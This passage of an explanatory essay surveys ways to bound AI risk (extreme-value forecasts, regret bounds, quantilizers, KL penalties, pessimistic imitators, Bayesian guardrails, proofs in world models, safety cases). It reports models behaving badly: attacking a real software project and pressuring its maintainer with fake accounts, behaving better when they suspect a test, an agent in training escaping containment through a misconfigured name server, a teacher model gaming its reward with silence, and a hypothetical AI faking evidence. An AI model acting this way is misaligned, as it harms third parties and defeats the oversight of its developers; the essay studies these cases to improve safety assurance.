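$$\ln\frac1n = a\,Q(n)+b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose the worst query in 100 elicits the behaviour with probability $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1 in 60.

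Researchers tested such forecasts by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measuring how likely several Claude models were to produce a specific harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the worst query, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

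They also had models answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying themselves elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average. A model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does when it can act freely.

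Forecasting to within a factor of ten is impressive when the alternative is no estimate, but an error of that size could easily change whether a model is judged safe to release. The forecasts also cover only behaviours that the designers have thought to measure. Jones and colleagues draw test and deployment queries from the same distribution, but acknowledge that real adversaries adapt their queries to the model.

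### When use differs from the test

Designers can sometimes allow for a difference between testing and use. If no kind of situation is more than $K$ times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most $K$ times the rate in the test. When the plant in Section 4 switched entirely to the small supplier that had provided 1% of its chemicals, $K$ was 100. A record of 3,010 sound batches from before the switch would give an upper bound on the fault rate of 1 in 1,006 before the switch and about 1 in 10 after it. The true rate after the switch, 1 in 20, is within that bound. If use includes a situation that never came up in testing, $K$ is infinite and the test provides no bound.

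Some guarantees hold even when the conditions of use differ from those of testing. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), Steinhardt argued that frequentist methods can work without assumptions about where data come from. In Steinhardt's example, someone bets on horse races after seeing other people's bets. After a fairly small number of races, this person can be sure of having done almost as well as the best of the other bettors, even if there are a billion other bettors and someone fixes the races.

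A standard method gives each of $N$ advisers a weight of 1. After each race, it multiplies an adviser's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the adviser's loss, between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. The bettor follows an adviser picked at random in proportion to weight. The best adviser's final weight can't exceed the total weight, and the total shrinks whenever the bettor expects to lose. Over $T$ races, these facts limit how far the bettor's expected loss $L$ can exceed the best adviser's loss $L^*$:

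$$L-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}\quad\text{for the best choice of }\eta.$$

With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, the excess is at most about 322, or 0.03 per race.

Yudkowsky replied with a case in which past performance is misleading. An AI that wants to maximise smiles makes people happy as long as that is the best way to get smiles. Once it is clever enough, it realises that its designers have misunderstood its goal and fakes evidence to keep them from finding out. When it has nanotechnology, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky doubted that Steinhardt's favourite algorithm could handle this case.

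The regret bound would still hold in this story, but it would be useless. It compares the bettor with advisers only on the races that take place, and the bettor can lose at most 1 per race. The catastrophic decision to trust the AI therefore adds at most 1 to the regret, and there are no later races in which to count what people have lost.

Steinhardt thought the case was a poor test of any method, because any proposed solution would involve a lot of hand-waving, and expected an agent near human ability to cope with changes of context. Another commenter objected that people often handle such changes badly. Steinhardt nevertheless suggested giving the AI an extra action, "query programmer", with a small fixed penalty such as 0.001. The AI would ask whenever it couldn't show that acting alone was nearly as good, and would gradually become more independent. Yudkowsky's rough idea was an AI that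 learns what people value and asks its programmers when its model is ambiguous. Both ideas are close to asking the engineer, as the agents in Section 7's theorems do. But the smile-maximiser is certain of its goal, so it has no reason to ask.

Steinhardt also argued that Bayesians face the same problem, because someone still has to justify giving low prior weight to worlds that seem normal until the present decision but in which that decision turns out badly.

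Suppose designers assign a 90% probability to an agent being safe, 9% to its causing a disaster in 1 use out of 100, and 1% to its behaving perfectly in tests and badly afterwards. After 3,010 clean tests, Bayesian updating reduces the 9% to almost zero. But the 1% rises to 1.1%, and a billion more clean tests would leave it there, because a safe agent and one that behaves well only in tests produce the same test results.

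### Agents that notice the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident mentioned in Section 4 took place in July 2026, during a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

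In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often models would attack a third party outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
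| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

GPT-5.5's clean record is a mild version of Yudkowsky's case. When it did not attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the exercise. OpenAI's more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attacked more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because they overcame such obstacles. A designer who tested only GPT-5.5 could have mistaken an inability to attack for restraint.

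Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more encouraging. But they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the newer Claude models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests.

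Suspicion that a test is fake can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs. A model may attack more readily when it treats a situation as fake than it would in the real world, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate could be too high.

Test awareness could greatly weaken the bound that the rule of three gives. If a model makes no attacks in 300 independent runs, the upper bound on its attack rate is 1%. But if it suspected a test in 270 of those runs, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the bound on its attack rate in that situation is about 10%. The bound should be higher still if the model recognised a test in some of those 30 runs without mentioning it.

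Asking a model what it would do is an even less realistic test, and in one case it would have given designers almost no warning of an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work in the incident to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such edits, the model usually said when asked that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds, but it attacked in every run when it resumed the task. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 runs in 25.

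Researchers can look for test awareness inside a model as well as in what it writes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's analysis linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

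A small experiment suggests that recognising a test can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment measures agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. If the result is right, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could make its cheating look about five times rarer than it is. The 34% may also be too low, since the model could have suspected a test in some of those runs without the added line.

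## Can a guarantee be built from the designers' beliefs?

Designers who can't tell from tests whether an agent is safe may still trust something else, such as the habits of the people who have run the chemical plant for years. Several proposals start from one such belief and derive a bound that holds no matter how wrong the designers' other beliefs are. The bound's value depends on whether that trust is justified and on how much an agent can achieve without departing from what the designers trust.

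### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, whose argument with Kosoy about regret bounds is covered in Section 2, proposed an agent of this kind, the quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of the work, illustrates the problem using the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution $\gamma$ over actions that the designers consider safe enough, ranks the actions by score, and keeps the best ones that together have probability $q$ under $\gamma$. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to $\gamma$, instead of looking for the action with the highest score.

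Picking from a fraction $q$ of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by $1/q$, and the other actions drop to zero. So if $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of taking action $a$, then $Q(a)\le\gamma(a)/q$. For any cost function $c$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

Suppose the plant's operators choose settings that cause an explosion once in a million batches. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes an explosion at most once in 10,000 batches. The designers don't have to know which settings are dangerous, and the bound holds no matter how bad their scoring rule is. The explosion rate reaches the bound when every dangerous setting is in the top 1%.

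If the designers know only the average cost under $\gamma$, they can't do better than the quantilizer. Any policy that gives some action more than $1/q$ times its trusted probability breaks the guarantee, because all of the cost might come from that action. Among the policies within this limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, since it puts as much probability as the limit allows on the highest-scoring actions.

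Lowering $q$ raises the score but weakens the bound. Suppose the payoffs of the operators' settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an explosion lowers the payoff by about 1,000.

| $q$ | Average gain over the operators | Highest possible expected loss from explosions | Lowest possible net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.10 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1.00 | 2.37 |

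The designers need to know the operators' accident rate to fill in the third column, and a rate of one in a million is hard to establish, as the trials in Section 8 showed. The approach also requires success to be much more common than disaster among the trusted actions. If only one in a billion of the operators' plans would solve a hard problem, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to find one that does, and this puts the bound on the risk far above 1.

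The cost has to be non-negative, so the designers have to count harms without subtracting benefits. Otherwise, the bound can fail. Suppose half of the trusted actions do 1 unit of good that the score misses, and half do 1 unit of harm. Their average cost would be zero, so the bound of $1/q$ times that average would also be zero, but the quantilizer might pick only from the harmful half.

### Many actions in a row

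If the agent quantilizes each batch separately and the risks are independent, the chance of an explosion grows with the number of batches. Over 1,000 batches, it is about 0.1% for the operators and at most 9.5% for the quantilizer with $q=0.01$.

The guarantee is much weaker if a disaster takes several steps. Suppose the plant explodes only when three particular settings follow one another, and the operators choose each of them independently 1 time in 100, so they cause an explosion once in a million attempts. If each of those settings has the highest score at its step, the quantilizer picks all three and the plant is certain to explode. Over $T$ steps the factor $1/q$ becomes $(1/q)^T$, which here is $100^3$, or a million.

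Ranking whole plans instead of single actions avoids this, because the factor is then $1/q$ for the entire plan, but it also removes most of the benefit. In the bell curve example, the best 1% of 1,000-batch plans earn on average only about 84 more than the operators, or 0.08 per batch, compared with 2.67 when the agent quantilizes each batch separately.

One simple approximation is to draw 100 plans from the trusted distribution and take the best. This makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was under that distribution, so the same bound applies. This is practical for short answers from a language model, but getting the best one in a million requires a million drafts. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

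### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models already do something similar. They first train a base model to predict text that people wrote, and then use reinforcement learning to make it score well on some reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the base policy $\beta$,

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\Big].$$

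This penalty limits an average, whereas the quantilizer limits every action. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to about 38%. The penalty still rules out actions that $\beta$ never takes, since giving them any probability makes the divergence infinite. Limiting the total change in probability instead would be worse, because with a limit of 1%, an agent could take a disastrous action 1% of the time even if the trusted policy never took it.

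Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the base policy is only a model of the people the designers trust. Training ensures that the model allows for whatever those people do, but not that it rules out what they would never do. Even if the plant's engineer never vents gas, an imitator that has watched for a while may give venting a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always vents then has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the engineer.

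Their main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator $\xi$, which considers every computable model of the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. Take any event $E$ that has never happened before. Every model $\nu$ has a slightly longer twin that behaves the same until $E$, like the hypotheses that keep the Golden Handcuffs agent cautious in Section 7, but this twin then maximises the agent's reward. After $E$, the imitator therefore still gives reward-maximising behaviour a fixed share of its belief, and the agent can adopt that behaviour at a limited cost. For any target value $v$ below the best attainable, some policy does better than $v$ with a divergence, in bits, of less than

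$$K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program (as in Section 7), $U$ is the agent's utility function, $h$ is the history so far, and $d$ is a constant. The third term is the hardest to judge, though choosing a convenient $v$ can make it smaller. The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it runs afterwards.

More training data barely helps. The description of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet gets longer as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that no one has recorded.

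### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open language model, played both a teacher and a student in a conversation. Reinforcement learning changed only the teacher. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

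With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student scores a neutral 0.5, so a long exchange of silences earns a high total reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence and continuing used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the original teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

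A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough for an agent to always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student's remarks with silence, so the agent's behavior had probably moved further from that of real people than from that of the base model. With the same total budget, silences were no rarer in longer conversations, and in the 20-nat case they were more frequent. Developers who track the penalty per token could easily miss this, because the same one-off penalty looks smaller when they average it over a longer text.

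The experiment modestly confirms the theory. It shows an agent accepting a one-time penalty to push an imitator into behaviour that people wouldn't show, which is the step the theorem depends on. But the result was only a rude teacher rather than a catastrophe, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward.

### Taking the lowest probability

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one plausible model assigns zero probability to the engineer venting gas, the imitator does too.

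The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1. Suppose one model expects the engineer to choose the new procedure 70% of the time and the standard one 30%, and another expects 50% for each. The lowest values are 50% for the new procedure and 30% for the standard one, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 20% of the time.

A model belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model has prior weight $w$ and $\alpha<\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true model never leaves the set. While the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the real engineer does, so any policy close to the imitator is at least as close to the engineer. The agent also asks for help less and less often, and the cubes of its probabilities of asking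 have a finite sum, even over infinite time.

Here the designers' prior only has to give the truth enough weight, and the agent plans for the worst possibility that the evidence hasn't ruled out. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, or even approximate it reliably. Cohen and colleagues consider using several neural networks to represent these possibilities, but where a catastrophe could happen, they wouldn't endorse this without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant ones. An agent that has to stay close to what people might do will also achieve less than a superhuman one could.

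### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to a guardrail, a separate system that checks each action an agent proposes. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which exactly one member has the right theory of the world. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Following whichever member predicts the most harm is always safe, but it lets any member with an unfounded theory veto an action, so the guardrail considers only theories that still fit the evidence.

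Let $P(\tau\mid D)$ be the posterior probability of theory $\tau$ given the data $D$, and $P(H\mid x,\tau)$ the chance of harm that the theory predicts for an action in context $x$. The first result assumes that the data are i.i.d., meaning that each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. The guardrail looks for the theory

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_{\tau}\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H\mid x,\tau),$$

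which is both fairly plausible and fairly alarming. After some finite amount of data, the true chance of harm never exceeds the one that $\tilde\tau$ predicts. This requires a countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one with some positive prior weight, however small. The theorem doesn't say how much data is enough.

An agent's data are rarely i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees next. The second result drops that assumption and uses the same kind of set as the pessimistic imitator. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

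$$P(H\mid x,\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in\mathcal M_\alpha}P(H\mid x,\tau).$$

The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating on data from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's posterior probability doesn't rise on average. The chance that the posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times the prior is therefore at most $\delta$. For example, a true theory with a prior of 1 in 500 has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping below 1 in 10,000.

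Suppose the plant's guardrail allows the new procedure only if the chance of a fault is below 1 in 1,006. Otherwise, the agent must ask the engineer. After some months, the agent has three theories left.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a fault | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults are rare | 98.5% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.00049 |
| A supplier is unreliable | 1.49% | 1 in 100 | 0.00015 |
| A tank is contaminated | 0.01% | 1 in 2 | 0.00005 |

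Averaging gives a chance of about 1 in 1,450, so designers who go by expected utility use the new procedure. The i.i.d. rule picks the first theory, because it has the largest product, and also allows the procedure. Here it is even less cautious than averaging; its guarantee starts only once there is enough data. For the second rule, the designers must say how much prior weight the truth had. If they are sure it was at least 1 in 50 and want 95% confidence, they can set $\alpha$ just below 0.001. The bound is then 1 in 100 and the agent asks. If they are sure only that it was at least 1 in 500, the contaminated-tank theory also counts and the bound rises to 1 in 2.

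So the second guarantee needs a lower limit on the prior weight of a theory the designers can't identify, and nobody can get that limit from the data. With a broad prior over detailed theories of the world, a justifiable limit would be tiny, and the guardrail would block nearly everything.

### How the guardrail did in a test

Bengio and colleagues tried several guardrails on a simple game. An agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds, and a payout above some limit made the machine explode, which killed the agent and ended the game. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. A guardrail with a very small $\alpha$ prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with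 less reward and more deaths, and sometimes the reverse.

This result is disappointing for the worst-case version, at least in a small game where the prior was exactly right and the averaging guardrail risked little by trusting it. A test with a misleading prior would have been more informative about the case the theorem is meant to cover.

The allowed risk per step also matters. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, many agents died when the allowed risk was 10%, since taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of death.

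The data may also record harm wrongly. Suppose the plant's agent can switch off the fault sensor. While the sensor works, the theories "harm is a faulty batch" and "harm is a sensor alarm" fit the records equally well, so no amount of ordinary data favours the first. But with a small enough $\alpha$ both theories stay in the set, and if tampering with the sensor counts as harm under the faulty-batch theory, that theory can block the first attempt. An average over the two theories would block it only if the faulty-batch theory had enough weight.

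Bengio founded a non-profit called LawZero in 2025 to develop systems of this kind. Its central proposal, Scientist AI, is a system without goals that generates theories to explain data and answers questions by averaging over them. It is intended partly as a guardrail for other agents. Averaging is easier than searching for the most alarming plausible theory, but it does not provide the bound. Neural networks would also have to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues list the errors in that approximation as an open problem, especially if the agent proposing the actions learns where the errors are.

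### Proving that a system is safe in a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a broader family of approaches, each with three parts. A world model describes how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states what must not happen. A verifier then provides an assurance, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the agent meets the specification in the world model.

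The reactor from Section 5 makes a small example. Its temperature deviation $x$ doubles every minute without cooling, and the controller applies cooling with gain 2. Let the world model say that the real effect of the cooling is within 40% of what the controller expects, in either direction, and that random disturbances never exceed 1 degree. The specification is that the deviation stays within 5 degrees. Whatever happens inside the model,

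$$|x_{t+1}|\;\le\;0.8\,|x_t|+1,$$

so a reactor that starts within 5 degrees stays there forever. The verifier would reject the controller with the weaker gain of 1.5.

If the pump loses 60% of its power, the reactor overheats even though the proof is correct, because the proof is about the model. Applying it to the reactor depends on someone's belief that the model is accurate. For the reason Ord and colleagues gave in Section 4, designers who are only 99% sure that the model leaves out nothing important could still face a risk of about 1%, however small a risk the verifier proves.

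Dalrymple and colleagues expect this objection. They say the world model need only describe what matters for the specification, but it should cover every relevant effect and, where possible, exaggerate the dangers, so that the possibilities it allows include what actually happens. That is a good answer for a reactor with one pump, but exaggerating the dangers can rule out useful controllers. If the model allows the cooling to be wrong by up to 60% in either direction, no proportional controller passes. An agent that writes software or advises governments affects its surroundings in so many ways that a model broad enough to be believable may rule out everything useful.

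The specification can be incomplete as well. A requirement like "within 5 degrees" is easy to check, but "do no serious harm to anyone" has no agreed formal meaning. Bengio and colleagues would treat the interpretation as uncertain too, and keep several readings in the posterior. They regard it as an open question whether the whole programme can succeed.

Some researchers hope to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that predict well and are simple enough to analyse formally, and points to earlier work in which researchers could measure how far such a model departs from the system it describes. This would replace part of the designers' judgement with a measurement, but the measurement would cover only the conditions researchers tested. Average accuracy is also the wrong target, because a model of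 the reactor could be right 99.9% of the time and wrong only when the pump fails. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, argues that good predictions don't make a world model safe, because errors can enter through what the system observes, what it remembers or how it evaluates plans, and then persist through later updates.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of speculative research, launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop tools for such proofs. The approach looks most promising where engineers already have trustworthy models, as they do for pumps, power grids and some software.

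### What developers write down now

Companies that build the most capable models offer arguments instead of proofs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's early guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), say that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines call full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concede that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described more broadly how the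 company manages risk from a model's training to its release.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes that account in detail. OpenAI uses four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet rely on a model's alignment alone. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of the isolation. Once employees use a model for real work, with access to the internet and company code, OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring.

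The research stage is close to a worst-case standard because OpenAI assumes that a model might try to escape and asks whether the containment would hold. This still requires trusting the containment. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training used a misconfigured name server to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating 3 minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. A central control can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

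These figures measure how quickly OpenAI reacts, which matters a lot when harm takes hours to unfold. They don't measure the probability of a disaster despite all the layers. Layers can also fail together, like the separately written programs in Section 8, so a safety case that covers each layer only separately could leave out most of the risk.

The standards' wording doesn't give a number either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before deploying it. OpenAI (2026) still called that framework its foundation in May, but by August it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

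"Acceptable" and "sufficiently" suggest a threshold, like the tolerated failure probability $\delta$ in a frequentist guarantee, but they come without a value for $\delta$ or a list of the environments in which it must hold. They also don't specify an expected utility, which would require both a probability of disaster and an estimate of how bad it would be. In practice, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The system ultimately depends on the beliefs of a few people, who don't have to state those beliefs in a form that anyone else could check.

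In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole industry. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of auditors verifying safety cases.

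Requiring companies to state a probability would not fix this by itself, since a company could write 1 in a million as easily as the plant's designers wrote 1 in 2,000. But it would at least let outsiders compare the number with what happens. If a developer had estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a research model would reach the internet, one incident like September's would have been strong evidence against the argument behind that estimate.
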